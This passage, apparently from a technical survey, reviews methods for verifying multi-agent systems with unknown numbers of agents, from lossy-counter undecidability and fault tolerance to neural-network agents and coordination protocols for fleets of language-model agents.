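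When agents can leave, a counter may shrink at any time, so Kouvaros and colleagues base their undecidability proof on the lossy counter machines mentioned earlier. To add 1, the environment and an agent not yet in use act together, and every departure from a counter is a loss. Before the program starts, the environment can set the counters to any values and choose any line. The formula requires that the program always halts from there. No algorithm can decide this for every lossy machine, so verification is undecidable for open systems. (The environment sometimes has to wait for a new agent, and the formula must disregard paths on which it waits for ever.)

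Safety, however, is decidable for open systems. A system with extra agents can do whatever it could do without them, because the extra agents can leave first. If a violation is reachable from a state, it therefore remains reachable when agents are added, so the backward search used for broadcast protocols works here too. It works even with zero tests, because an agent that blocks one can always leave.

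### Turning an open system into a closed one

For two classes of open system, Kouvaros and colleagues reduce the problem to the one for a fixed number of agents. They add two states to the template, for agents that have not yet joined and agents that have left, and the actions *join* and *leave*. Since only finitely many agents take part in any run, a closed system of some size can reproduce it. (Agents outside the system perform a null action, which the others must ignore. The printed definition omits this, and taken literally it would freeze the system as soon as anyone left.)

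In the first class, *collective* systems, an agent's next state doesn't depend on whether other agents perform the same action. An agent therefore can't detect whether it is alone, so these systems work like the closed synchronous ones, and verification is decidable. Systems with mutual exclusion are not in this class.

The second class, *interleaved* systems, has the asynchronous, agent-environment and global actions of the earlier asynchronous model. Verification remains undecidable, so the procedure is only partial. It first tries the existing methods on the transformed system. If they give no answer, it looks for a cutoff for the original closed system and applies it to the transformed one, provided that newcomers can't disturb the other agents. To ensure this, a newcomer must be able to perform only global actions. Each such action must be possible in exactly one other state and lead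 to the same next state from both, so that the newcomer ends up in the same state as the others.

The proof that the cutoff carries over to open systems covers agents that join but not agents that leave, and the cutoff can fail when agents leave. Suppose a global action *go* moves newcomers to the waiting state and leaves waiting trains where they are. The controller allows *go* even on red, which turns the light green. After this has happened three times, the controller lets a waiting train crash. In the closed system, *go* is never possible on red because the train in the tunnel blocks it, so no train ever crashes, and checking two trains is enough for formulas about pairs. In the open system, a train can leave while it is in the tunnel, which makes *go* possible. Once three trains have left this way, a fourth can crash. If the first step gives no answer, the procedure checks at most two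 trains and wrongly reports that the system is safe.

Kouvaros and colleagues implemented both methods in a tool called MCMAS-OP and tried it on robots moving along a track and on the train tunnel. The robots' goal region is positions 2 and 3, position 4 is forbidden, and their sensors may be off by one.

| System | Property | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | A robot in the goal region stays there as long as it is present | True |
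| Robots | Every robot always knows that no other robot will ever be in the forbidden region | True |
| Robots | A robot that has halted is in the goal region | True |
| Trains | If the light is green, the tunnel is empty, and if a train is inside, the light is red | True |
| Trains | Two trains are never in the tunnel together | True |
| Trains | A red light eventually turns green | False |

Building the robot model took 30 seconds and produced 1.49 million states, while building the train model took about two milliseconds and produced 45. The last property fails because a train may leave the system while it is in the tunnel, after which the light stays red for ever.

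The second robot property should be false under the definition of knowledge above, because no robot is present at the start and an absent robot knows nothing. But in the transformed system, a robot that hasn't joined yet has a local state like any other, so it can know things under the definition for closed systems. This probably explains the reported result. The discrepancy would disappear if the property required only the robots that are present to have the knowledge.

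### A limited share of faulty agents

An agent that breaks down may stay in the system and mislead the others. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017) look for the share of faulty agents that a system of any size can tolerate. Their tool, MCMAS-PFI, derives a faulty agent template from the correct one. An agent with the faulty template may behave correctly throughout, or any of its actions may cause an error in one variable. For example, a true-or-false value may flip, a number may change by one in the wrong direction, or a variable may keep its old value when it should change.

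A designer can require that a property holds in spite of the faults, or only that it eventually holds again after a fault. Checking every possible mixture of correct and faulty agents would be of little use, because the property might fail only when nearly all of them are faulty. The tool therefore limits the faulty agents to one in λ, where λ is a whole number. It does so by adding an initial phase in which the environment assigns the templates. If λ is 4, the first three agents get the correct template and the fourth gets the faulty one, and this repeats until a joint action starts the actual run. A system of ten agents then has two that may be faulty. (Some passages give one faulty agent for every λ *correct* ones, which would make the share a fifth.)

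Kouvaros and Lomuscio call the technique sound and complete, but this is true only of the translation, which produces an ordinary parameterised problem in the asynchronous model. Verification in that model is undecidable.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the tool to the Alpha algorithm for robot swarms. A faulty robot may take a wrong direction, be unable to turn, misjudge whether it is connected, or fail to switch its mode of motion. They checked whether every correct robot knows it will be connected infinitely often. They found that the swarm tolerates the faults for λ = 4 but not for λ = 3, and conclude that the algorithm is robust as long as fewer than 33% of the robots are faulty.

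Two runs of the tool can't establish such an exact threshold. Setting λ = 3 allows two faulty robots out of seven (about 29%), whereas λ = 4 allows only one. The failure for λ = 3 may therefore occur with fewer than 33% of the robots faulty.

There is also reason to doubt the positive result for λ = 4. A robot with the faulty template may behave correctly throughout, so the result implies that the algorithm works when there are no faults. But in 2015 Kouvaros and Lomuscio found that the same property fails without faults for the same grid, sensor range and threshold. In the later paper, the robots start out "collectively" in every direction. This may exclude the run in which one robot goes west and all the others go east, but the paper refers to the earlier one for the formal model.

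The second reason is that the procedure as published can't produce the reported difference between λ = 3 and λ = 4. In the initial phase, an agent is ready to start as correct or as faulty, but the environment permits only one of these at a time. The system therefore fails the agent-environment test and needs the general procedure, which can answer "yes" only on the basis of its abstract system. After the initial phase, that abstract system contains "some correct and some faulty" agents for both values of λ, so the verdict should be the same.

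An abstraction that keeps more information about the counts can handle limits on the number of faults. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) uses such an abstraction for distributed algorithms in which a process waits for a certain number of messages before it acts. It replaces each count with an interval whose ends depend on the total number of processes and the number of faults the algorithm should tolerate. The method covers only what happens over time, not what the processes know.

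### What a group can force

Unlike a faulty agent, which goes wrong at random moments, an agent with its own goals chooses its actions to achieve them. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express what such agents can achieve. The ATL formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩Gφ means that agents 1 and 2 have strategies that together keep φ true forever, whatever the other agents do. *Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) replaces the numbers with variables for agents. One can then verify whether any two bidders could rig an auction, however many others take part.

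Agents in their model see only their own local state and remember nothing else, so a strategy assigns one action to each local state. The model has these limits because model checking would be undecidable, even for a single finite system, if agents could remember everything while seeing only part of the system.

The parameterised problem is still undecidable, because the agents can simulate broadcast protocols. As in open systems, an agent's next state depends on the set of actions the others perform, so a template can let an agent send a message only if all the others perform the matching receive action. Liveness is undecidable for broadcast protocols, and ATL can express it.

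Kouvaros and Lomuscio recover a decision procedure for systems whose agents share resources under two conditions. First, every template state must be either a resource, which only one agent can take at a time and can always release, or a state that any number of agents can enter together. Second, taking a resource must not use up other agents. For example, a system breaks the second condition if an agent can take a lock only when another agent moves to a dead end at the same moment. The number of rounds before the lock becomes unavailable then depends on the number of agents, whereas an abstract model would let the rounds continue for ever.

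For systems that obey both rules, Kouvaros and Lomuscio build an abstract model like the earlier ones, with each count capped at one. They state that a formula holds at every size exactly when it holds in this model.

This is correct for formulas that don't negate a statement about strategies. The proof treats negation as straightforward, but a formula with negation can express that something is possible. Suppose agent 1 can reach a state only if it is alone or if two other agents perform different actions at the same time. It can then reach the state in a system of one or three agents, but not two. The abstract model uses the same abstract state for all systems with other agents in the initial state, so it doesn't show that agent 1 fails in a system of two.

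In the tunnel example, the controller admits an ordinary train only if no priority train is requesting entry. Kouvaros and Lomuscio report that one priority train can't keep the ordinary trains out for ever, but any two can. One of the two enters while the other keeps requesting entry, so the controller always has a priority request pending.

With the templates as printed, however, a single priority train can block all the ordinary trains without ever using the tunnel. After asking to enter, it may repeat its request instead of going in, and as long as it does, the controller never admits an ordinary train. To get the reported result, the template would have to force a train to enter once the controller admits it.

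According to Kouvaros and Lomuscio, their abstraction for strategies doesn't work for formulas about knowledge, and the one for knowledge apparently can't be extended to strategies.

### Strategies that depend on numbers

None of these methods can express a majority vote. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) presents a model in which the next state depends on how many agents perform each action. The conditions for moving to a state can add and compare these numbers, as in "yes votes exceed no votes". The number of agents can also change at every step.

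A supervisor controls only some of the agents. The formula ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩Gφ means that C controlled agents have a joint strategy that keeps φ true forever against N uncontrolled agents. Both C and N can be variables, so one can verify whether some number of controlled agents is enough against any number of uncontrolled ones.

In their example, defenders hold a fortress with three entrances, and the attackers must overcome all three in the same night to capture it. An entrance falls if it has fewer defenders than a fixed minimum. It also falls if the attackers there outnumber the defenders, unless there are enough defenders to make the entrance impregnable.

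Suppose the minimum is one defender at each entrance, and the three entrances become impregnable with 10, 12 and 15 defenders respectively. Nine defenders, three at each entrance, can hold out against eleven attackers. Twelve attackers can send four to each entrance and capture the fortress. But ten defenders can hold the fortress forever against any number of attackers if they all stand at the first entrance.

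The verification problem is decidable for every system of this kind with finitely many states. For each state, the algorithm checks whether the controlled agents can divide themselves among the actions so that every response by the other agents leads to a desired state. This condition involves only adding and comparing whole numbers, and by a classical result, an algorithm can decide all such statements. The algorithm repeats this check until the set of good states stops changing. Extra controlled agents never do harm because they can stay idle, which keeps formulas with variable numbers of agents manageable. If either group has a bounded number of agents and the number of actions is fixed, the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

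This is possible because the agents have no local states. Their numbers affect only the next step, so those numbers can't store the value of a counter from one step to the next. De Masellis and Goranko can therefore compare numbers exactly without making the problem undecidable, but they can't describe what a particular agent has done or what it knows. A robot's position, for example, would have to be part of the global state, which can record positions for only a fixed number of robots.

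### Recent work with a fixed number of agents

In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Berthon, Katoen and colleagues fix a finite set of agents but leave the exact probabilities of events open. In their example, two companies share a river, and each can either treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its wastewater, the quality has a 50% chance of rising and a 50% chance of falling. Such figures are usually estimates, so a robust strategy has to work even if the true value is, say, 45%.

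If each probability can deviate by at most a given amount, an algorithm can check in polynomial space whether a group of agents has a robust strategy within a given memory limit. This result does not cover agents that join the system later.

*PANDA* (2026) describes an architecture in which agents join, leave and fail while they form teams to carry out tasks. The paper specifies the main protocols in TLA⁺ and checks them with the model checker TLC. The verified properties include that every completed task had agents with all the required capabilities, and that every task eventually completes or fails if the scheduling is fair. But TLC explores one finite configuration at a time, so these checks don't prove the properties for every number of agents.

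## Agents controlled by neural networks

Nearly all the templates so far have finitely many states and programmed rules. Engineers often train agents instead, and a trained agent usually runs a neural network, which maps one list of real numbers, such as positions and speeds, to another. With real numbers, verification can be undecidable even for a single agent, so the unknown number of agents is no longer the only obstacle.

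### A tape in the digits of a number

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, study one agent that repeatedly observes an environment and acts on it. The environment's state is a list of real numbers, and it may have several possible next states. The agent's network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant to get a number z, and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is called ReLU. (The last layer outputs z itself.)

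Akintunde and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether such a system eventually reaches a given kind of state, even if the environment is deterministic. Their proof represents a Turing machine's configuration with four numbers: the current state, the symbol under the head, and two decimals whose digits list the symbols to the left and right of the head, starting with the nearest cell. The tape symbols are 0, 1 and 2.

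For example, suppose the left part is 0.12, the symbol under the head is 1 and the right part is 0.21. If the machine writes 2 and moves right, the new left part is (2 + 0.12) / 10 = 0.212. Multiplying the right part by 10 gives 2.1. Its whole part, 2, is now the symbol under the head, and the remaining 0.1 is the new right part. Either the environment or the agent's network can do this arithmetic, so the system reaches the halting state exactly when the machine halts.

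*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) rejects this proof because a ReLU network can't compute the whole part of a number. The whole part jumps from 1 to 2, whereas the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. This objection is correct for arbitrary numbers, but the proof needs only numbers with the digits 0, 1 and 2. Those that start with 1 are never above 1.222…, and the next possible value is 2. A network's output can therefore rise from 1 to 2 between those two values and still be correct for every tape. The network in the proof does this, so the result stands.

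The computation uses the digits of a number as its memory, rather than the number of agents. A real computer stores only about 16 digits per number, so it has finitely many states. But three such numbers have up to 2¹⁹² combinations, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, far too many to list.

### Limiting the number of steps

Akintunde and colleagues make the problem decidable by allowing only formulas about a bounded number of steps. Their formulas replace G, F and U with AXᵏ ("on every path, after k steps") and EXᵏ ("on some path, after k steps"). These formulas can still require the system to be safe for the first ten steps, but not forever.

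Along a path of k steps, the agent uses its network at most k times. Each time, every ReLU node either outputs its input z, with z at least 0, or outputs 0, with z at most 0. Choosing one of these cases for every node leaves only linear inequalities, provided the environment's rules are also linear in each of finitely many cases. There are finitely many choices, so an algorithm can try each one and check whether the resulting inequalities have a solution. In practice, a solver for *mixed-integer linear programming* represents each choice by a variable that is 0 or 1 and rules out many combinations at once. One calculation can cover a whole range of starting states, such as all altitudes between two limits.

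The calculation can still be very large. If the environment has b possible next states at each step, checking a formula with AXᵏ requires covering bᵏ paths. The problem is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

Akintunde and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called VENMAS and first tried it on an agent crossing a frozen lake. The lake is a 3 × 3 grid of tiles, two of them holes, and the agent may slip sideways, so b is 3. The agent's network has two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 32 nodes each. VENMAS proved in 111 seconds that the agent doesn't fall into a hole in the first ten steps, and the time roughly tripled with each additional step. The result also covers all later steps, because there are only nine tiles and the agent can get to any tile it will ever reach within eight steps.

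Their other example has no such shortcut. In it, nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 nodes, advise a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft. VENMAS found that the advice can fail if the pilot is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards an aircraft about 130 feet below. Even if the pilot follows the advice, the two altitudes may be less than 100 feet apart after three seconds. With the faster of VENMAS's two encodings, most questions about the first ten seconds took under three seconds to answer. A few near the boundary between safe and unsafe took up to half an hour, and one was still unanswered after an hour.

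### Neural perception in any number of agents

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) applies a time limit to the synchronous model, where agents see which actions occur but not how many agents perform them. An agent's local state now consists of a private state and a percept. Programmed rules still determine which actions the agent may perform in each local state and how its private state changes. At the end of each round, the agent's neural network computes a new percept from the new private state, the old percept and the environment's new state.

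For a formula about m agents, a single *zero-one agent* represents all the others. Its state is the set of template states that at least one of them occupies, as in the earlier abstraction with each count capped at one. In each round it performs one or more allowed actions for every state in the set, and its next state is the set of resulting template states. The network needs to run only once for each state in the set, however many agents are in that state. The abstract system consists of the m named agents, the zero-one agent and the environment.

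Kouvaros and colleagues prove three theorems about what these systems can do in any given number of steps, k:

- The abstract system can match every instance with more than m agents.
- Some instance is large enough to match the abstract system.
- Every instance can match all smaller ones, as in the original synchronous model.

The second theorem depends on the time limit. In the flare example, no finite number of robots could follow the abstract model's loop forever, but a large enough number could follow it for any given finite number of steps. If a is the number of actions in the template, aᵏ unnamed agents are always enough for k steps, because each group can divide equally among its chosen actions and still be large enough for the remaining steps. There is therefore no need to test for spurious loops.

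For formulas that use only "on all paths", the procedure checks the abstract system and S(m), and the formula holds for every number of agents exactly when it holds in both. The third theorem makes the check of S(m) unnecessary, because any failure in S(m) would also occur in S(m + 1), which the abstract system covers.

For formulas that use only "on some path", the procedure finds the smallest n for which S(n) can match the abstract system for k steps, then checks every instance from S(m) to S(n). If the formula is true in S(n), then n is an emergence threshold; otherwise there is none. A simpler method would also work, because whatever is possible in S(m) is possible in every larger instance. Checking S(m) alone therefore shows whether the formula holds at every size. If the formula is false in S(m), checking the abstract system shows whether a threshold exists. If a threshold exists, one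 can find it by checking S(m + 1), S(m + 2) and so on until the formula becomes true.

The formulas have no knowledge operator. Adding the usual one would remove the time limit, because it considers all reachable states, however many steps away they are. For example, an agent whose local state never changes would know q exactly when q always holds. Comparing only states reached after the same number of steps, as for an agent with a clock, would keep the time limit.

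### The guarding game

Kouvaros and colleagues tested their procedures on a colony that needs guards. Each agent starts with 3 points of health and dies at 0. In each round, an agent either guards and loses 2 points, or rests. A resting agent gains 1 point, up to a maximum of 4, if another agent is guarding, and loses 3 points if none is.

The network's only input is the agent's health, and its output determines whether the agent volunteers. Volunteers may guard or rest, and other agents must rest. Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. The training games had four agents that all used the same network. It has two hidden layers of four nodes each.

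They first asked whether any two agents can both be alive after k rounds. The table gives the times VENMAS took.

| Number of agents | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 s, true | 1.46 s, false | 5.49 s, false | 61.47 s, false |
| 3 | 0.13 s, true | 0.30 s, true | 0.52 s, true | 133.28 s, true |
| 4 | 0.53 s, true | 1.19 s, true | 2.31 s, true | 4.28 s, true |
| 5 | 1.15 s, true | 3.41 s, true | 17.74 s, true | 95.83 s, true |
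| 6 | 5.09 s, true | 17.58 s, true | over an hour | over an hour |

The emergence threshold is therefore 2 for two rounds and 3 for three to five rounds. Simple arithmetic explains why. Two agents do best if one guards in the first round and the other in the second, which leaves both with 2 points. In the third round, anyone who guards dies, and if nobody guards, both die. Three agents can take turns:

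| Round | Agent on guard | Health afterwards (agents 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4, 4, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 4, 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2, 4, 2 |

After round 5 their health is the same as after round 2, so they can repeat rounds 3 to 5 forever, assuming the network makes agents with 3 or 4 points volunteer. The model's initial state has volunteers with 3 points. The formulas with a time limit can't express that the colony can survive forever.

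The second question was whether two or three given agents are alive after k rounds on every path. The answer is no for k = 1, because all the volunteers may rest, and for every later round, because dead agents stay dead. But VENMAS returned no result within an hour for k = 3 and k = 6, and it took 2,197 seconds for three agents and k = 5.

The failure comes from the programmed rule that volunteers may rest, not from the network. Forcing volunteers to guard would be worse, because the agents all start in the same state and run the same network. They would all guard in the first round, drop to 1 point and die in the second.

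The game doesn't need a method for neural networks. Health has only five possible values, so one could run the network on each and replace it with a table of five answers. If agents with 3 points volunteer, the resulting template has five states. The abstract system for two named agents has at most 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 states, and the earlier methods for synchronous agents can check it without a time limit.

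The method is more useful for networks whose inputs can take too many values to list, such as positions or camera images, but these networks are usually much larger. Six agents playing five rounds use the network 30 times, which gives the solver 240 ReLU nodes, and it already could not finish within an hour. A network with two hidden layers of 64 nodes would give it sixteen times as many. The difficulty also depends on how many nodes can be settled in advance. Each aircraft network has 100 hidden nodes, but VENMAS could often work out beforehand which of the two cases applied to a node. The zero-one agent, however, adds work because the network has to run separately for each state the unnamed agents may be in. If agents always have two actions to choose from, there may be up to 1,024 such states after ten steps.

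### Agents with memory

The networks described so far have no memory of their own. Hosseini and colleagues study systems with a fixed number of agents controlled by *recurrent* networks, which carry some numbers over from one step to the next. Verification is decidable for properties with a time limit but undecidable for properties without one, even with a single agent. For properties without a time limit, they therefore use methods that may return "unknown".

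To prove that a property always holds, Hosseini and colleagues look for an *invariant*, which is a set of states that contains all the initial states and that the system cannot leave once inside. If the property holds in every state in the set, it always holds. One search starts with the initial states and adds the states the system can reach from them until there are no new ones. Another starts with all conceivable states and works out which states the system can be in after one step, two steps and so on, until the property holds in all of them. The steps before that point must be checked separately.

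They refute a claim that an event eventually happens by looking for a path that returns to an earlier state, including the contents of the memory, without the event happening. The system could then repeat the loop for ever. However, their printed algorithm checks only whether the sets of states reachable at two different times overlap. Suppose a number starts between 0 and 1 and grows by 0.5 at each step. After one step it is between 0.5 and 1.5, which overlaps with the starting range, so the algorithm would wrongly conclude that the number may never reach 3. A correct test must check that a single path returns to its own earlier state.

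In one experiment, a network has to balance a pole on a moving cart. Hosseini and colleagues proved in about 5 to 12 seconds that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 nodes keeps the pole within the required limits forever. A network with one layer of 32 nodes was much harder to check, and some questions about it were still unanswered after 10,000 seconds. The proofs apply to a model that replaces the nonlinear functions of the real physics with piecewise-linear ones.

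They tested properties without a time limit only on single agents. For two and four agents that have to spread out over landmarks, they checked at most nine steps, and the verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

### Unlimited time and any number of agents

Later work on trained agents mostly fixes the number of agents or simplifies the system. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists agents with memory and systems of several agents as the settings where the limits of current methods are clearest. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks each agent separately, so an engineer must first split a requirement on the whole team into one per agent. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026)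 replaces the networks with decision trees that imitate them, and the resulting proofs apply to the trees.

Control theory offers a way to cover unlimited time and any number of agents together, though only for certain properties. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves that controllers which stabilise a line of five trucks also stabilise any longer line. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, want to ensure that a small disturbance, such as one truck braking, doesn't grow as it passes along the line. They train a neural network for each agent i to compute a number Vᵢ that measures how far the agent is from its desired state. A verifier for neural networks then checks that, at every step,

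new Vᵢ ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|,

where j runs over agent i and its neighbours, and dᵢ is the outside disturbance to agent i. The weights γᵢⱼ for each agent must add up to at most 1 − ε, for some fixed ε above 0.

If M is the largest of all the Vᵢ and D is the largest disturbance, the largest value after one step is at most (1 − ε)M + ψD, and the same argument applies to every later step. Without disturbances and with ε = 0.1, the largest value falls to less than a tenth of its original size within 22 steps, however many trucks there are. Each check involves only one agent and its neighbours, so a longer line that repeats the same arrangements needs no new checks.

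Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, extend this approach to agents that must reach goals without colliding, and transfer controllers and proofs from small systems to larger ones with the same structure. They point out that earlier work on a similar idea, the graph control barrier function, lacked formal verification. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses a graph control barrier function, which must satisfy its safety condition for every number of agents at or above some minimum. Training a network to satisfy a condition doesn't prove that the network satisfies it everywhere.

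These methods are consistent with the undecidability results, because failing to find a suitable function Vᵢ doesn't show that the system is unstable. They require each agent to depend on only a few neighbours, and they prove stability and collision avoidance, not arbitrary formulas about time or knowledge.

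## What a tool can promise about AI agents in unknown numbers

In an agent built on a large language model, the model repeatedly reads text, chooses an action such as running a program or sending a message, and reads the result. These models are far too large for the methods of the previous section, which were hard to apply even to models with a few hundred nodes. But the agents in a fleet coordinate through ordinary software, and we can verify that software without predicting what the model will choose.

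Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes one such fleet. In this experimental feature of the company's coding agent, a lead session starts teammates, each a separate session. The agents share a task list and message one another through mailboxes. Claude decides how many teammates to start unless the user gives a number. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and an agent can claim a pending task once the tasks it depends on are complete. A file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same task at the same time.

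### One task on the list

Suppose we want to prove that two agents never hold the same task. We can model a single task as the environment. For this task, an agent is either free (F) or holding it (H), and all agents start free. The action *claim* takes an agent from F to H and the task from pending to in progress. *Complete* takes the agent back to F and the task to completed. An agent working on some other task counts as free, and we ignore dependencies, which can only delay a claim. The requirement is

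for all distinct i and j: AG¬(Hᵢ ∧ Hⱼ).

As in the train tunnel, arithmetic is enough. The number of agents in H is 1 while the task is in progress and 0 otherwise, however many agents there are. The same argument works for every task on the list, so the number of tasks doesn't matter either. It also works if agents come and go, because newcomers start free and a departure can only reduce the number of holders.

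### Four verdicts

A tool that checks such a requirement can return one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What a deployer may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for every size | No fleet that fits the model can violate the requirement | Whether the real fleet fits the model |
| Violated at size n | The requirement doesn't hold at every size, and the reported path shows how n agents break it | Other sizes, unless failures carry over to them |
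| Checked up to size N | Fleets of at most N agents that fit the model meet the requirement | Every larger size, unless N is at least a proven cutoff |
| No answer | Nothing about the requirement | Every size the tool hasn't settled |

Suppose an engineer adds a timeout that returns a task to pending if its holder takes too long. Two agents can now violate the requirement. Agent 1 claims the task, the timeout reopens it, and agent 2 claims it while agent 1 is still working. Every larger fleet can fail in the same way, because the extra agents can stay free. Extending a violation to larger fleets needs its own argument, since some properties fail for two agents but hold for three, as the voting example showed. A spurious path in an abstract model doesn't count as a violation.

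Checking every team size up to N gives a full guarantee if the software prevents more than N agents from starting. If agents can join and leave, the check must include joining and leaving. Checking only teams of exactly seven agents guarantees less, because it covers smaller teams only if their failures would also appear in a team of seven.

"No answer" may mean that the tool ran out of time or memory, or that it found a suspicious path in the abstract model but could not reproduce it in any instance. Neither result counts as even weak approval of the system, but a suspicious path gives the engineer something to examine.

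### What an every-size verdict takes for granted

The template must allow everything that the deployed agents do. Nobody can write down a finite table of when a language model will claim a task, so we can treat its choices as arbitrary and let the template perform any action the software would accept. The proof then covers whatever the model chooses and depends only on what the software enforces, such as rejecting a claim on a task that isn't pending. If only a written instruction stops agents from marking someone else's task as completed, the template must allow them to do so. Two agents still can't hold the same task, because nobody can claim a completed one, but a task that depends on the wrongly marked task may start too early.

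Treating choices as arbitrary limits what we can prove. A model might hold a task for ever, so we can't prove that every task gets done. Statements about knowledge are also affected, because a real agent's local state includes all the text in its context, so it can rule out more than the template can. A proof that the holder of a task knows that nobody else holds it carries over to the real agent. A proof that an agent does *not* know a password doesn't, since the password may be in a message that the template ignores. (A language model that "knows" a fact in this sense may still get it wrong when asked.)

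There must also be finitely many kinds of agent. Only permissions matter for coordination, so teammates with different models, roles and free-text instructions can be the same kind. Anthropic's software gives the messaging tool to every teammate that runs in the lead's terminal, and also the task tools if the session has a task list, even if the teammate's role definition excludes these tools. If we treat agents' choices as arbitrary, one template covers all these teammates, and the lead needs a second.

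The hardest premise to satisfy is probably that all interaction passes through modelled actions. Teammates may edit the same files, and the user can message any teammate directly. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of a travel booking. An agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the old date. No two agents held the same task, so the proof about the task list is correct, but it doesn't prevent this error.

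Mailboxes cause another problem because they may hold any number of messages, even if we treat the content of those messages as arbitrary. Two finite-state programs can simulate a Turing machine if they exchange messages through unlimited first-in, first-out queues, so verification can be undecidable even for two agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the meaning of natural-language messages can also drift from round to round without an obvious error at any single step. No check on the form of messages can remove this difficulty.

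Lastly, the tool must support the formula. Many methods can handle "no two agents hold the same task" but not "a majority of the reviewers approved". Even a supported formula may not express what the deployer meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports how well language models translate requirements into formal languages. For linear temporal logic, which describes single paths, 44% to 86% of translations had the right meaning, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. For a language that describes planning problems, the figure was 25% to 34% on one benchmark. In both cases, over 90% of the translations were well-formed, so a tool would accept most of the wrong ones and might prove them for every number of agents.

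### Verified protocols for language-model agents

Most verification work on language-model agents covers systems with a fixed set of agents. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found only two studies that verify several agents together, and both merge the system into a single automaton.

In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, designs the protocol. From a description of the task, it lists the agents, locks and message channels, then writes each agent's steps. Wherever an agent must make a decision, the protocol contains an explicit choice, and the model checker TLC explores every branch. When TLC finds an error, Claude uses the path that led to it to repair the protocol. Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 tasks with three to seven agents. Thirty protocols passed on the first attempt, and the others needed one to four repairs. The largest protocol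 had 7.7 million states, and TLC checked every protocol in under a minute.

A pass means that the protocol has no deadlock, two agents never hold the same lock, and no locks or messages are left over at the end. It applies only to one particular team with queues of limited length, usually three messages. In 5 of the 29 repairs, TLC had run out of time, and the remedy was to shorten the queues or simplify the protocol's retry handling. The running system kept the original retries, so it no longer matched the verified protocol exactly.

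Xia and colleagues then ran the tasks in four ways with agents based on a smaller model, gpt-5-mini. Each row of the table covers 432 runs.

| How the agents coordinate | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompt, with a monitor that rejects undeclared operations | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the prompt, without this monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
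| A mediator performs all lock and message operations | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A chat room without a protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. The monitor checks whether an operation exists in the protocol, not whether it comes at the right point. According to Xia and colleagues, the remaining deadlocks in the first row occurred because agents took steps out of order. The proof was correct, but these agents didn't follow the template it assumes.

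Khan verifies how agents share data. In the model, an agent reads data, generates text for a while and then writes its results. With two agents, at most two data items and at most four operations, TLC found examples of four kinds of error, including the outdated read in the travel example. Khan proves the guarantees with Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. One result is that an agent never writes based on outdated data if it locks the data, or checks before writing that the data hasn't changed. Verus checks a deductive argument instead of searching through states, so these results aren't limited to two agents. However, they assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. Khan also reproduced a real error in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another.

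In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026) propose a guard that lets an agent act only if a condition about knowledge holds. In their model, each agent starts with one secret, and two agents exchange all their secrets when one calls the other. A guard might let agent a call agent b only if a doesn't know b's secret, so it would permit their first call and deny a second. For a fixed set of at least three agents, an algorithm can evaluate any guard built from conditions such as "a knows that b has c's secret". The result doesn't cover conditions about what a knows about b's knowledge of such facts. Nasiri and colleagues point out that their theorems apply to the model and don't show that an implementation matches it.

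A lighter approach is to check messages while the system runs, which doesn't require exploring the state space. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software that tests each message in a negotiation against fixed rules. Such a monitor can't show whether the agents will later get stuck.

### If the deployer knows the maximum size

Every real deployment has a finite number of agents. If the deployer knows that there will never be more than fifty, the problem is decidable, because a tool can check the system at each size from one to fifty. Undecidability might therefore seem to have no practical importance.

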